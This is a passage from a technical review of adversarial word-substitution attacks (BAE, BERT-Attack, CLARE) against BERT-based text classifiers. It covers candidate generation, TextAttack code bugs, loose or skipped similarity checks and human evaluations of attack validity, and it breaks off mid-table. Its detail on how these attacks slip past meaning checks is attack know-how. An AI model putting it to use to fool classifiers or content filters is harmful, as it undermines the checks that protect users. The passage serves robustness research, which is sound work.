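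CLARE adds merging. All three of its actions put a blank into the text and fill it with one token, so they differ only in where the blank goes. For a text x₁ … xₙ and a position i:

- Replace: x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ ___ xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ
- Insert: x₁ … xᵢ ___ xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ
- Merge: x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ ___ xᵢ₊₂ … xₙ

In a merge, the model may fill the mask with one of the two merged words. Replacing "New York" with "York", for example, only deletes "New".

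Li, Zhang and colleagues define the set of candidates for a blank as

Z = { z′ ∈ V : p_MLM(z′ | x̃) > k and sim(x, x̃_z′) > ℓ }

V is the vocabulary of the masked language model, x̃ is the text with the blank, and x̃_z′ is the same text with the token z′ in the blank. The first condition requires the language model to give z′ a probability above k, so that it fits the context. The second requires the filled text to have a similarity above ℓ to the original text x. CLARE then queries the target classifier f with every member of Z and picks the one that gives the correct label y the lowest probability:

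z = argmin p_f(y | x̃_z′), over all z′ in Z

The small k here is a minimum probability, not the number of candidates K in BERT-Attack.

The paper gives candidates for a news item about the US government's "cybersecurity chief", who had resigned:

| Action | Blank | Top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | ___ chief | security, surveillance, cryptography, intelligence, encryption |
| Insert | cybersecurity ___ chief | technology, defense, intelligence, program, project |
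| Merge | ___ | chief, consultant, administrator, scientist, secretary |

TextFooler can't change "cybersecurity" because its embedding has no entry for the word. CLARE's candidates all make readable sentences, but many change the facts. For example, a surveillance chief does a different job from a cybersecurity chief. Such changes may not matter for a topic classifier, but they matter more for MNLI, where the label depends on exactly what the sentence states. In one of the paper's MNLI examples, CLARE changed "nothing happened" to "nothing unexpected happened", which allows for the possibility that something expected happened.

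Merging can also preserve the meaning well. In a news item about Qualcomm, CLARE changed "a network the chipmaker is building" to "a network Qualcomm is building". A masked language model can propose "Qualcomm" because the name occurs earlier in the sentence, whereas no synonym list would include it under "the chipmaker".

Two variants of BAE, BAE-I and BAE-R/I, can insert a word without replacing its neighbour. The CLARE paper by Li, Zhang and colleagues says that BAE inserts words only next to a word it has replaced, but that is true only of BAE-R+I. CLARE's new operation is merging, which the paper applies only to noun phrases. On AG News, CLARE's success rate was almost the same with insertion alone (68.1%) as with replacement alone (66.7%).

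The paper's version of CLARE finds the best action for each position once, using the original text, and then applies these actions in order of their effect. TextAttack's recipe instead repeats the search after every change.

### How strict to be about probability

BERT-Attack takes a fixed number of candidates at each position, while CLARE takes every token that exceeds a minimum probability and passes the similarity test. The difference matters most where the context nearly determines the word. After "Los", BERT might give "Angeles" 99% of the probability. BERT-Attack would still take 47 or more alternatives, nearly all of them nonsense, whereas a minimum probability would exclude most of them.

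Li and colleagues tested BERT-Attack on IMDB with a minimum probability for candidate words. This reduced the queries per review from 454 to 440, but after-attack accuracy rose from 11.4% to 12.4%, meaning the attack failed on ten more reviews out of 1,000. Low-probability candidates therefore add few queries and occasionally succeed. A larger K also raised the success rate, while sentence-encoder similarity fell by less than 2%. Li and colleagues conclude that the additional candidates are reasonable substitutes. But a stable similarity score is weak evidence for that if swapping "good" for "bad" doesn't reliably lower the score.

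Li, Zhang and colleagues tested CLARE on AG News with each of its two conditions removed in turn. For the version without a minimum probability, they drew 200 random tokens from the vocabulary for each blank and kept those that passed the similarity test. They measured fluency as perplexity under GPT-2, a left-to-right language model, and the original texts had an average perplexity of 62.8.

| | Success rate | Perplexity | Added grammar errors per text | Similarity |
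|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 79.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| No minimum similarity | 82.4% | 86.8 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| No minimum probability | 95.7% | 162.8 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Restricting CLARE to words the masked language model predicts, instead of allowing random words, lowers its success rate by almost 17 percentage points but makes the altered texts much more fluent. This restriction also contributes more to the similarity score than the similarity test does. Removing the minimum probability for the model's predictions lowers the score by 0.15, while removing the minimum similarity lowers it by 0.06.

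The choice of language model affects the quality of the text more than the success rate. CLARE normally uses a compressed version of RoBERTa, a later model of the same type as BERT. With BERT instead, the success rate was about the same (78.4%), but CLARE changed 8.3% of the words instead of 6.1%, and similarity fell from 0.76 to 0.71. Li, Zhang and colleagues suspect that BERT's predictions are less efficient against a classifier built from BERT. Garg and Ramakrishnan similarly suggest that BAE-R is sometimes weaker than TextFooler against BERT because the words BERT predicts may barely change the classifier's internal representation of the text.

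If that is right, BERT-Attack's idea of using BERT against its own fine-tuned versions weakens the attack. But RoBERTa may simply make better predictions. Using both models to attack a classifier built from RoBERTa could separate the two explanations, because the disadvantage would move from BERT to RoBERTa only if it came from shared parameters.

### Candidate generation in TextAttack

TextAttack's *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM* is the module that generates replacement words for all three attacks. It contains one class, WordSwapMaskedLM, with two methods. "bae" masks the word and serves BAE and CLARE, and "bert-attack" leaves the word in place. The April 2024 version of the code treats the main settings as follows:

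| Setting | Default | Effect with "bae" | Effect with "bert-attack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| max_candidates | 50 | Collects words that pass the first filters until it has 50 | Takes the top 50 tokens at each position, then filters |
| min_confidence | 0.0005 | Stops at the first token below this probability | None |
| window_size | Unlimited | None | None |
| max_length | 512 tokens | No candidates for words past the limit | No candidates for words past the limit |

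With "bae", the minimum probability of 0.0005 has an effect only when BERT is confident. If the top token has a probability of 99%, the other tokens share the remaining 1%, and at most 20 of them can reach 0.0005.

As of June 2026, TextAttack's documentation described window_size as the number of surrounding words that go to the language model. In the April 2024 code, however, the word-swap class stores the number but never uses it. BERT always gets the whole text, up to 512 tokens, so setting a small window saves no time. The classes for inserting and merging words do apply the window. TextFlint, another toolkit for testing language software, saves time by giving its masked language model only one sentence of a long text.

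Both methods reject the original word and anything that isn't a single word. "bae" also rejects punctuation and strings without a letter. When the original word is a single token, "bert-attack" discards predictions that are only pieces of words. "bae" removes the mark that identifies a piece and keeps the rest, so a fragment such as "ing" can become a candidate. None of these filters checks meaning, which TextAttack leaves to the constraints.

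Capital letters cause a smaller problem. The default version of BERT uses only lower case. The class doesn't restore capitals and compares words exactly, so it treats "perfect" as a new candidate for "Perfect". This swap has no effect on a classifier that ignores case, but the attack may succeed against a case-sensitive one just by removing a capital letter.

TextAttack's insertion and merging differ from the CLARE paper in three ways:

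- TextAttack puts the new word before position i, not after it. It can therefore add a word at the start of a text but not at the end, while the paper's version can do the reverse.
- TextAttack's *WordMergeMaskedLM class* merges many pairs besides noun phrases, such as an adverb with an adjective or a verb with a noun.
- The April 2024 merging code ignores the list of permitted positions. It searches the whole text for suitable pairs, so it can merge function words and words that the attack has already changed, which the recipe is supposed to leave alone.

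Together these rules allow a merge of "no plot" into "plot", which removes the negation. Only the similarity test could then prevent it.

The most consequential error in the April 2024 code affects BERT-Attack's sub-word combinations. After computing the perplexity of every combination, the code calls Python's sorted() function, which returns a sorted copy and leaves the original list unchanged. The code doesn't store the copy, so it takes the first K entries of the unsorted list.

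The order of that list determines which candidates remain. Python generates the combinations with the last piece changing fastest, so the first K entries combine BERT's top prediction for every earlier piece with each of its K predictions for the last piece. In the "flightless" example, the code takes the top row of the table: "flightless", "flights" and "flighty". It therefore keeps "flighty", which means fickle, and drops "wingless", the best substitute.

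BERT's input includes the original word, so its top prediction for each leading piece is usually the original piece. For a word split into several pieces, the attack therefore gets mostly the same beginning with up to 47 other endings (7 if K is 8), and many of the resulting combinations are not real words. If the single-word filter removes some of them, the attack fills the gap with combinations that use the second prediction for the preceding piece. The long perplexity calculation does not affect the result.

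The attack's success rate probably falls only slightly, since even skipping words split into several pieces made little difference in Li and colleagues' test. The quality of the altered texts may suffer more, because readers easily notice invented word endings.

In August 2026, Morris and colleagues released version 0.3.11 of TextAttack, which still lists BERT-Attack "with subword expansion". According to the June 2026 documentation, the class selects combinations by perplexity, but the same description appeared above the faulty code in the April 2024 version, so it isn't evidence of a fix. Anyone who runs the recipe should check that the installed code stores the sorted list, and should check the code behind older BERT-Attack results from TextAttack before relying on them.

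## Whether the altered text keeps its meaning and its label

A masked language model can propose "bad" as a replacement for "good", so an attack needs some other way to reject words that change the meaning. If it accepts one, the classifier may be right to change its label, but the change still counts as a successful attack.

A swap can also change the meaning of a text without changing its label. "The pizza was cold" and "The soup was cold" mean different things, but both are complaints. An adversarial example only has to keep the original label, but the automatic checks measure similarity of meaning. People disagree about these attacks partly because readers label the text in some studies and judge whether the meaning is the same in others.

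### The automatic checks

The recipes for BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE use four checks:

- Stop words: lists of these function words normally include "not", so none of the three attacks can replace a negation.
- Part of speech: BAE's check protects the grammar but not the meaning, since "good" and "bad" are both adjectives.
- Share of words changed: BERT-Attack's limit of 40% allows eight changes in a 20-word sentence, and one can be enough to reverse a review.
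- Sentence-encoder similarity: all three recipes set a minimum, and this is the only check that tries to measure meaning.

The similarity settings differ widely:

| | BAE | CLARE | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum cosine similarity | 0.936 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Largest angle this allows between the vectors | 21° | 46° | 78° |
| Text compared | 15 words around the change | 15 words around the change | Whole text |
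| Texts shorter than 15 words | Not checked | Not checked | Checked |

BERT-Attack's minimum cosine similarity is close to 0, the value for two vectors at a right angle, so its check can pass texts that are almost unrelated. Comparing whole texts weakens the check further, because changing one word affects the vector of a 150-word review less than that of a 15-word window.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested how well the encoder detects bad swaps. They took AG News texts that TextFooler had attacked and replaced one to ten of the words it had changed. In each run, the new words were all one type, such as synonyms, antonyms or random words. They then measured similarity in a 15-word window.

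Even with random common words, the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80. CLARE's minimum of 0.7 would therefore accept many random words if the language model proposed them. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and the scores for the types of swap overlapped so much that no threshold could separate good swaps from bad ones. A stricter threshold reduces the number of changes an attack can make, but it doesn't specifically remove the ones that reverse the meaning.

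### Where 0.936 comes from

Garg and Ramakrishnan give BAE's similarity threshold as 0.8, not 0.936. Comments in TextAttack's recipe explain the difference. BAE's program reuses TextFooler's code, which leaves out a division by π. If θ is the angle between the two sentence vectors in radians, the usual formula and the one in the code are apparently

angular similarity = 1 − θ/π  and  score in the code = 1 − θ

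A score of at least 0.8 means that θ is at most 0.2. Inserting 0.2 in the usual formula gives

1 − 0.2/π ≈ 0.936

The recipe uses 0.936 as a minimum cosine similarity, but 0.936 is an angular similarity. It corresponds to an angle of 0.2 radians (11°), whose cosine is 0.980. A minimum cosine of 0.936 allows angles up to 0.36 radians (21°), so the recipe's threshold appears to be looser than the one it should reproduce.

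The corresponding figures for TextFooler support this reading. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) converts TextFooler's threshold from an angular similarity of 0.841 to a cosine similarity of 0.878. Both correspond to an angle of 0.5 radians.

### Short texts escape the check

The BAE and CLARE recipes in TextAttack skip the similarity check for texts shorter than the 15-word window. Garg and Ramakrishnan's example of a harmful swap, from "the food was good" to "the food was bad", has four words, so the similarity check wouldn't run. "Bad" also passes the other checks. If the classifier correctly labels "the food was bad" as negative, TextAttack records a successful attack.

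BAE's own program had nearly the same gap. According to correspondence quoted in the recipe, it lowered the threshold to 0.1 for short texts, which meant accepting almost everything. This affects the published results, because many of the test texts were short. Garg and Ramakrishnan used seven datasets, and in four of them the average text had fewer than 15 words:

| Dataset | Average words |
|---|---|
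| MPQA (opinion phrases) | 3.2 |
| TREC (questions) | 7.6 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 10.3 |
| Yelp (restaurant reviews) | 11.7 |

BAE's Yelp set contains short texts, unlike the long reviews used to test BERT-Attack. Against BERT, the average similarity of BAE-R's outputs was 0.77 on Amazon and 0.76 on MPQA, well below what the threshold should have allowed. Much of BAE's measured success on these datasets therefore came without an effective check on meaning.

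### Where the recipes depart from the papers

The most important difference between the published attacks and their TextAttack recipes is how they handle antonyms. For sentiment tasks, the BAE and BERT-Attack papers both describe a filter that uses counter-fitted embeddings to remove antonyms, but neither recipe lists such a filter. On reviews, the recipes can therefore replace praise with criticism more easily than the published attacks can.

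In one respect, the BAE recipe is stricter than the original program. The recipe compares each new text with the original text, whereas the program compared it with the text just before the latest swap, which allows small changes to add up. If the threshold lets each swap turn the sentence vector by 0.2 radians, five swaps can turn it by as much as 1 radian, lowering the cosine similarity to the original text to 0.54.

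Hauser and colleagues measured the effect of this loophole in TextFooler, which also compares each text with the previous one:

| Sentence-similarity check in TextFooler | Success rate, AG News | Success rate, Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Against the previous text | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Against the original text | 25.0% | 49.2% |

The check had hardly any effect until they compared each altered text with the original.

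Unlike the original procedure, TextAttack's recipe for BERT-Attack applies the similarity threshold during the search, so when a swap scores too low, the attack can try another word. In correspondence quoted by TextAttack, the attack's designers explain that they removed low-scoring texts after the attack had finished. They set the minimum separately for each dataset, between 0.4 and 0.7 for sets like IMDB and between 0 and 0.2 for sets like MNLI. TextAttack uses 0.2 for every dataset, so on IMDB it accepts texts that the original procedure would have discarded. On MNLI the original procedure had almost no limit, although a single word can decide whether one sentence follows from another.

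### Human tests by the attacks' designers

Garg and Ramakrishnan had people evaluate texts that BAE had altered to attack a BERT classifier. For each of three sentiment datasets, they mixed 100 original texts with successful adversarial examples from BAE-R, BAE-R+I and TextFooler. Three annotators judged the sentiment of each text. They also rated its naturalness from 1 (certainly adversarial) to 5 (certainly original), after reading 50 other original texts to learn what the data looked like.

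| Texts | Correct sentiment, range over three datasets | Naturalness, two of the datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.3–95.7% | 4.26 and 4.35 |
| BAE-R | 84.3–85.2% | 3.91 and 3.89 |
| BAE-R+I | 79.3–83.8% | 3.71 and 3.76 |
| TextFooler | 79.1–83.1% | 3.17 and 3.41 |

With BAE-R, agreement with the original label fell by between 6 and 10.5 percentage points. It fell further with BAE-R+I on all three datasets, even though BAE-R+I's outputs had higher sentence-encoder similarity. Garg and Ramakrishnan conclude from this that the encoder is a poor measure of whether an altered text keeps its meaning.

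Li and colleagues tested BERT-Attack on IMDB and MNLI with 100 samples of original and altered texts for each task. Three annotators labeled the texts by majority vote. They also scored them from 1 to 5 for grammar and for what the paper calls semantics.

| | IMDB, original | IMDB, altered | MNLI, original | MNLI, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 91% | 85% | 90% | 70% |
| Semantic score | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
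| Grammar score | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The fall on IMDB could be chance, since with 100 texts of each kind the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points. The 20-point fall on MNLI is too large for that. Li and colleagues attribute it to how the dataset is built. The two sentences of a pair share many words, and changing one of those words makes the relation harder to judge. In one of their examples, "Some rooms have balconies" becomes "Many rooms have balconies", while the second sentence of the pair says that all the rooms have them. The original label, contradiction, depends on reading "some" as "not all". That reading is less natural for "many", so the classifier's new answer, neutral, is defensible.

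The semantic scores are hard to interpret. The original texts got only 3.9 and 4.1, so the annotators can't have been rating how closely each text matched its original. The small difference between the scores is therefore weak evidence that the attack preserves meaning.

To evaluate CLARE, Li, Zhang and colleagues chose 300 AG News items that both CLARE and TextFooler had attacked successfully. Five crowd workers judged each pair of outputs. They preferred CLARE's version as closer in meaning to the original in 56% of responses, and TextFooler's in 16%. For fluency and grammar, they preferred CLARE's version in 43% and TextFooler's in 9%.

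The workers also assigned topics. Their choices matched the dataset's labels for 68.0% of CLARE's outputs and 70.1% of TextFooler's, with a margin of about 2.5 points for each, compared with 71% of the original items. Agreement was low even for the originals. Some topics overlap, such as business and technology, and readers often disagree with the dataset about them. The result suggests that CLARE rarely changes the topic of a news item, but this is an easy test, since a story about baseball is still about baseball after several odd word swaps.

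The comparison of meaning was also lenient, because workers were told to ignore changed names and numbers. In one sports item, CLARE replaced "LOS ANGELES" with "Milwaukee NEXT", and a worker who followed the instructions would have ignored the change of city.

CLARE's published examples from Yelp are more doubtful. In one review, broth that "doesn't just taste like hot water" becomes broth that "doesn't just taste bland like hot water", and food that came out "fast" comes out "awfully fast". The review is still positive on balance, but less clearly. The human test didn't include reviews.

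### Stricter checks on TextFooler

Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label that people would choose. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) checked such claims for TextFooler and an older genetic-algorithm attack. They didn't test an attack that uses a masked language model, but their results show how much the choice of thresholds matters.

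Morris and colleagues argue that earlier studies should not have asked people to rate how "similar" two passages are, since raters may give a high score just because few words differ. Morris and colleagues instead asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set an average of 4 as the minimum. TextFooler's outputs averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In one of TextFooler's outputs, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, which fits the altered text.

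The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in 50% of TextFooler's outputs than in the original texts. People asked to tell real movie-review sentences from altered ones were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. They used further human ratings to set the minimum cosine similarity at 0.9 between the old and new words and 0.98 between the original and altered sentences, and they added the grammar checker. The table gives success rates against BERT, including the rates with one check removed at a time. SNLI, like MNLI, is a dataset of sentence pairs.

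| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Strict version | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Without the word check | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Without the sentence check | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |

Under the strict checks, the success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset, and the meaning ratings on the three sets of reviews rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. On MR, the genetic algorithm succeeded only 12.0% of the time under the same checks, even though it used 4,432 queries per text instead of 27, so a weak search doesn't explain the fall.

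The comparison of individual words limited the attack more than the other checks did. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, more than the ordinary TextFooler, even though every altered text had to reach a sentence similarity of 0.98. The recipes for BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE don't compare individual words. They rely on the sentence encoder, and this experiment suggests that the encoder alone can't ensure that a text keeps its meaning.

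### Human ratings of BAE and BERT-Attack

Hauser and colleagues used TextAttack to run two masked-model attacks, BAE and BERT-Attack, along with TextFooler and PWWS, against BERT classifiers for AG News and short Yelp reviews. For each attack, crowd workers judged 100 swaps, each shown in an 11-word extract with the changed word highlighted. They rated whether the change preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Another 100 swaps per attack were shown as pairs of words without context.

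In a trial run of the survey, many workers agreed that swapping "good" and "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentence. Hauser and colleagues added a warning and an example to the instructions, and rejected workers who failed control pairs such as "help" and "hindrance".

The ratings below are for swaps shown in context. An average above 5, "somewhat agree", counts as valid.

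| | Average rating | Valid swaps |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

The two masked-model attacks came last, and BAE had the lowest rating despite its high similarity threshold.

Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every swap in it is valid. They estimate the share of valid attacks as

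p(valid attack) ≈ Σ p(i) × p(valid swap)ⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words. For BERT-Attack, a one-word attack has a 7% chance of being valid and a two-word attack only 0.07² ≈ 0.5%. Over all attack lengths, the estimates are about 4% for TextFooler, below 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE.

These estimates use a strict standard, under which one imprecise noun in a long review makes the whole attack invalid, even if no reader would change the label. The formula also assumes that swaps are independent. Hauser and colleagues expect the true shares of valid attacks to be lower, since readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes than to accept each change on its own.

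The ratings may also be unfair to the original BAE and BERT-Attack programs, because TextAttack's recipes lack the antonym filters described in the papers. On AG News, BAE's replacement words occurred a median of about four times in the training texts, compared with 344 times for BERT-Attack's. Such rare words may well be word fragments, which the original BAE program filtered out but TextAttack's masking method let through.

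Hauser and colleagues then required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the old and new word in the counter-fitted embedding:

| | AG News, before | AG News, after | Yelp, before | Yelp, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 20.7% | 93.5% | 49.5% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 0.3% | 31.5% | 0.4% |

BAE almost stopped working, because very few words get a high probability from BERT, are close to the original word and pass the sentence encoder's check. BERT-Attack still succeeded on half of the Yelp reviews. But a limit of 0.5 doesn't guarantee valid swaps, since TextFooler already uses it and the workers accepted only 24% of its swaps.

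### How few candidates are synonyms

For each word that TextFooler had changed in the AG News test set, Chiang and Lee collected 30 unfiltered candidates from each of three sources and looked them up in WordNet. The table gives the average number of candidates of each type.

| | BERT, word masked | BERT, word visible | Counter-fitted embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
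| Synonym in another sense | 0.36 | 0.58 | 1.01 |
| Antonym | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Other form of the same word | 0.57 | 1.19 | 1.55 |
| Anything else | 28.93 | 27.99 | 27.22 |

(Chiang and Lee attribute masking to BERT-Attack and the visible word to BAE. It is the other way round, but this doesn't affect the measurements.)

The figures partly support BERT-Attack's decision to leave the word in place, since this almost doubles the number of true synonyms. But it also increases the number of antonyms, and true synonyms remain rare either way.

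WordNet is a narrow standard. Chiang and Lee treat words outside its lists as unlikely to preserve the meaning, but they didn't ask readers about them. CLARE replaced "the chipmaker" with "Qualcomm", which would count as "anything else" even though it preserves the meaning. So the share of usable candidates is probably higher than in the table, particularly if they only have to keep the label.

At most about one word in eleven has an antonym among its 30 candidates when the word is visible. This low rate probably understates the problem for reviews, because news items contain many nouns and names that have no opposite, while reviews depend on adjectives that have one. The search also favours antonyms, since in a review they are often the words that most lower the correct label's score.

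A check on word similarity can remove most antonyms. Chiang and Lee measured how well the counter-fitted embedding separates true synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.980 against antonyms but only 0.627 against words that are synonyms in a different sense. It scored 0.433 against other forms of the same word, so "recommends" tends to be closer to "recommend" than a real synonym is. A very strict similarity threshold therefore favours changes of tense or number. For example, one successful attack by the strict version of TextFooler changes "Skip the film" to "Skip the films".

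LanguageTool doesn't reliably catch the grammatical errors that word swaps introduce. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs into the wrong form in each of 1,039 error-free news items, it reported only 0.97 errors per item. When Morris and colleagues report no new grammatical errors for their strict attack, they mean that LanguageTool found none.

### The dispute over what counts as a success

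Hauser and colleagues conclude that the attacks succeed mainly by feeding BERT poor text, and that BERT is much more robust than the success rates suggest. Chiang and Lee consider the altered texts unsuitable for measuring a model's vulnerability, because they aren't reasonable inputs.

Users can tighten the thresholds, and both critical studies of thresholds found some attacks that survived. But after-attack accuracy then looks very different, so these results don't support the original figures. The strictest setting isn't necessarily the most accurate, either. Hauser and colleagues found that workers accepted some swaps below the limits of 0.9 and 0.98, so the strict version of TextFooler also discards valid attacks. The real success rate on its datasets probably lies between the strict and lenient figures.

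Another reply is that real attackers don't need to write well. Morris and colleagues accept that the right constraints depend on the situation. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar. Someone distributing an illegal PDF doesn't have to hide the alterations, because readers know about them and only care about the content. A spammer's message can be clumsy as long as people still understand the offer.

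In a security test, keeping the original label matters much more than fluency. A spammer gains nothing by turning an advertisement into a harmless message. Similarly, if a word swap turns a positive review into "the food was bad" and the classifier correctly labels it negative, the developer learns nothing. Broken English is also a flaw when the developer wants to know how the classifier handles ordinary customer reviews.

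Judged by whether the altered text keeps its label, the masked-model attacks do much better than the estimates of 1% and 2% suggest. In Li and colleagues' test, readers' accuracy on BERT-Attack's outputs was lower than on the originals by a relative 7% for IMDB and 22% for MNLI. Subtracting those shares from the attack's successes still leaves most of them. But the label tests were run by the attacks' own designers on about a hundred texts per dataset, with antonym filters that TextAttack's recipes leave out. Anyone running a recipe on reviews should add a check on word similarity and have several people label a sample of the successes without seeing the originals. The share of the sample that keeps its label gives a better estimate of the true success rate than any similarity threshold.

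## How far accuracy falls, compared with other automatic attacks

The success rates below include texts that readers would no longer give the original label, so they overstate how often the classifiers fail. They are still useful for comparing attacks on the same classifier and for finding which kinds of change a classifier can't handle.

### BERT-Attack, TextFooler and the genetic attack

In 2020, Li and colleagues ran BERT-Attack on fine-tuned BERT classifiers and compared it with TextFooler and a genetic attack from 2018. The genetic attack replaces words with their neighbours in an embedding. It keeps a population of altered versions of a text, and in each round it combines swaps from the more promising versions and adds random new swaps. It can explore many combinations this way, but it needs many queries.

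| Dataset (accuracy before) | Attack | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (95.6%) | BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| | TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| | Genetic | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 |
| IMDB (90.9%) | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| | Genetic | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| AG News (94.2%) | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
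| | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| | Genetic | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |

BERT-Attack and TextFooler lower accuracy by almost the same amount. They differ by 15 to 22 texts out of 1,000, which could be chance on a single dataset. On SNLI, when the attacks edited only the second sentence of each pair, TextFooler lowered accuracy further, to 4.0% compared with 7.4% for BERT-Attack.

BERT-Attack's clearer advantage is that it needs fewer changes and fewer queries. In an average Yelp review, it changed about six words and TextFooler about twenty. Part of this advantage may come from looser checks, since swaps that can change the meaning more can also move the prediction more. BERT-Attack's outputs scored slightly higher than TextFooler's on sentence-encoder similarity for Yelp (0.77 against 0.74) and AG News (0.63 against 0.57), and the same for IMDB. These scores don't rule out the effect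 of looser checks, because the encoder barely distinguishes synonyms from antonyms.

The genetic attack was weaker than BERT-Attack and much slower, taking 2,582 seconds (43 minutes) per IMDB review compared with 16 seconds. The genetic attack's IMDB result comes from only 50 reviews, so its margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

BERT-Attack changed the smallest share of words in the longest texts. On a dataset of real and fake news articles, which average 885 words, it lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 15.5% by changing 1.1% of the words, about ten per article. TextFooler changed about a hundred words per article and lowered accuracy only to 19.3%. Li and colleagues take the low rates on long texts as a sign that the classifier, unlike a human reader, bases its decision on a few words. They may be right, but a long text also gives the attack more words to try replacing, and BERT-Attack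 queried the classifier 1,558 times per article.

A larger classifier gave little protection. The accuracy of the larger version of BERT fell from 97.9% to 8.2% on Yelp and from 98.2% to 12.4% on IMDB. The accuracy of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, fell from 96.0% to 1.1% on Yelp.

### BAE with and without insertion

BAE's strength depends on whether it can insert words as well as replace them. Garg and Ramakrishnan report these accuracies for a BERT classifier:

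| Dataset | Before | TextFooler | BAE-R (replace) | BAE-I (insert) | BAE-R/I (either) | BAE-R+I (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 96.0% | 30.0% | 36.0% | 20.0% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| Yelp | 95.0% | 27.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 31.0% | 22.0% | 16.0% |
| MR | 85.3% | 30.7% | 44.1% | 32.1% | 20.3% | 19.2% |
| MPQA | 90.7% | 36.2% | 43.9% | 33.5% | 24.5% | 24.3% |
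| Subj | 97.0% | 69.5% | 77.2% | 74.6% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| TREC | 97.6% | 42.8% | 37.2% | 32.2% | 23.6% | 20.2% |

(Subj is a set of sentences that the classifier labels as subjective or objective.)

TextAttack's recipe includes only the BAE-R mode, which is weaker than TextFooler on every dataset except TREC. BAE-R+I is stronger than TextFooler on all seven datasets, by 11 to 23 percentage points. Someone who runs the recipe is therefore using a much weaker attack than the paper's headline results suggest.

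Allowing insertions as well as replacements lets the attack fool the classifier on more sentences. For 24.3% of the MR test sentences, BAE-R/I succeeded where BAE-R failed. For 12.9%, it succeeded where BAE-I failed, and 5.7% needed both kinds of edit.

On TREC, Garg and Ramakrishnan also varied the share of words that an attack could change. The classifiers stayed fairly accurate when the limit was 20% or less, and raising it beyond 40–50% made the attacks little more effective. TREC questions are so short that 50% is only three or four words.

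Garg and Ramakrishnan attribute BAE-R's weakness against BERT to the parameters that attacker and target share. If they are right, BAE-R should do better against classifiers with no connection to BERT. They also attacked an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which classifies a text by the short word sequences it contains:

| Target | Datasets on which BAE-R beats TextFooler | Average accuracy after BAE-R, compared with TextFooler |
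|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 of 7 | 6.7 points higher |
| LSTM | 6 of 7 | 5.5 points lower |
| CNN | 7 of 7 | 11.1 points lower |

The pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The LSTM and CNN also differ from BERT in having had no large-scale training in predicting words from context. A classifier with such training may make fewer errors when a replacement word suits its sentence, whichever model proposed the word. TextFooler's odd words ("citations disparate revel") would then lower BERT's accuracy more just because they don't fit.

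BERT-Attack's results also count against the explanation. The attack takes its words from BERT too, but it lowered accuracy on Yelp further than TextFooler did, by 1.5 points when the target was BERT and by 1.0 when it was an LSTM. Sharing parameters with the target did not visibly weaken the attack, although all four accuracies were so close to zero that there was little room for a difference.

### CLARE beside the other two

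Li, Zhang and colleagues compared CLARE with BERT-Attack and TextFooler on 1,000 shorter texts per dataset, again with BERT as the target. They also built a variant of TextFooler that uses GPT-2 to discard candidates that don't fit the context.

| | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Added grammar errors per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yelp** (original perplexity 51.5) | | | | |
| TextFooler | 77.0% | 16.6% | 163.3 | 1.23 |
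| TextFooler with GPT-2 filter | 34.0% | 17.4% | 90.0 | 1.21 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.8% | 10.7% | 90.8 | 0.27 |
| CLARE | 79.7% | 10.3% | 83.5 | 0.25 |
| **AG News** (original perplexity 62.8) | | | | |
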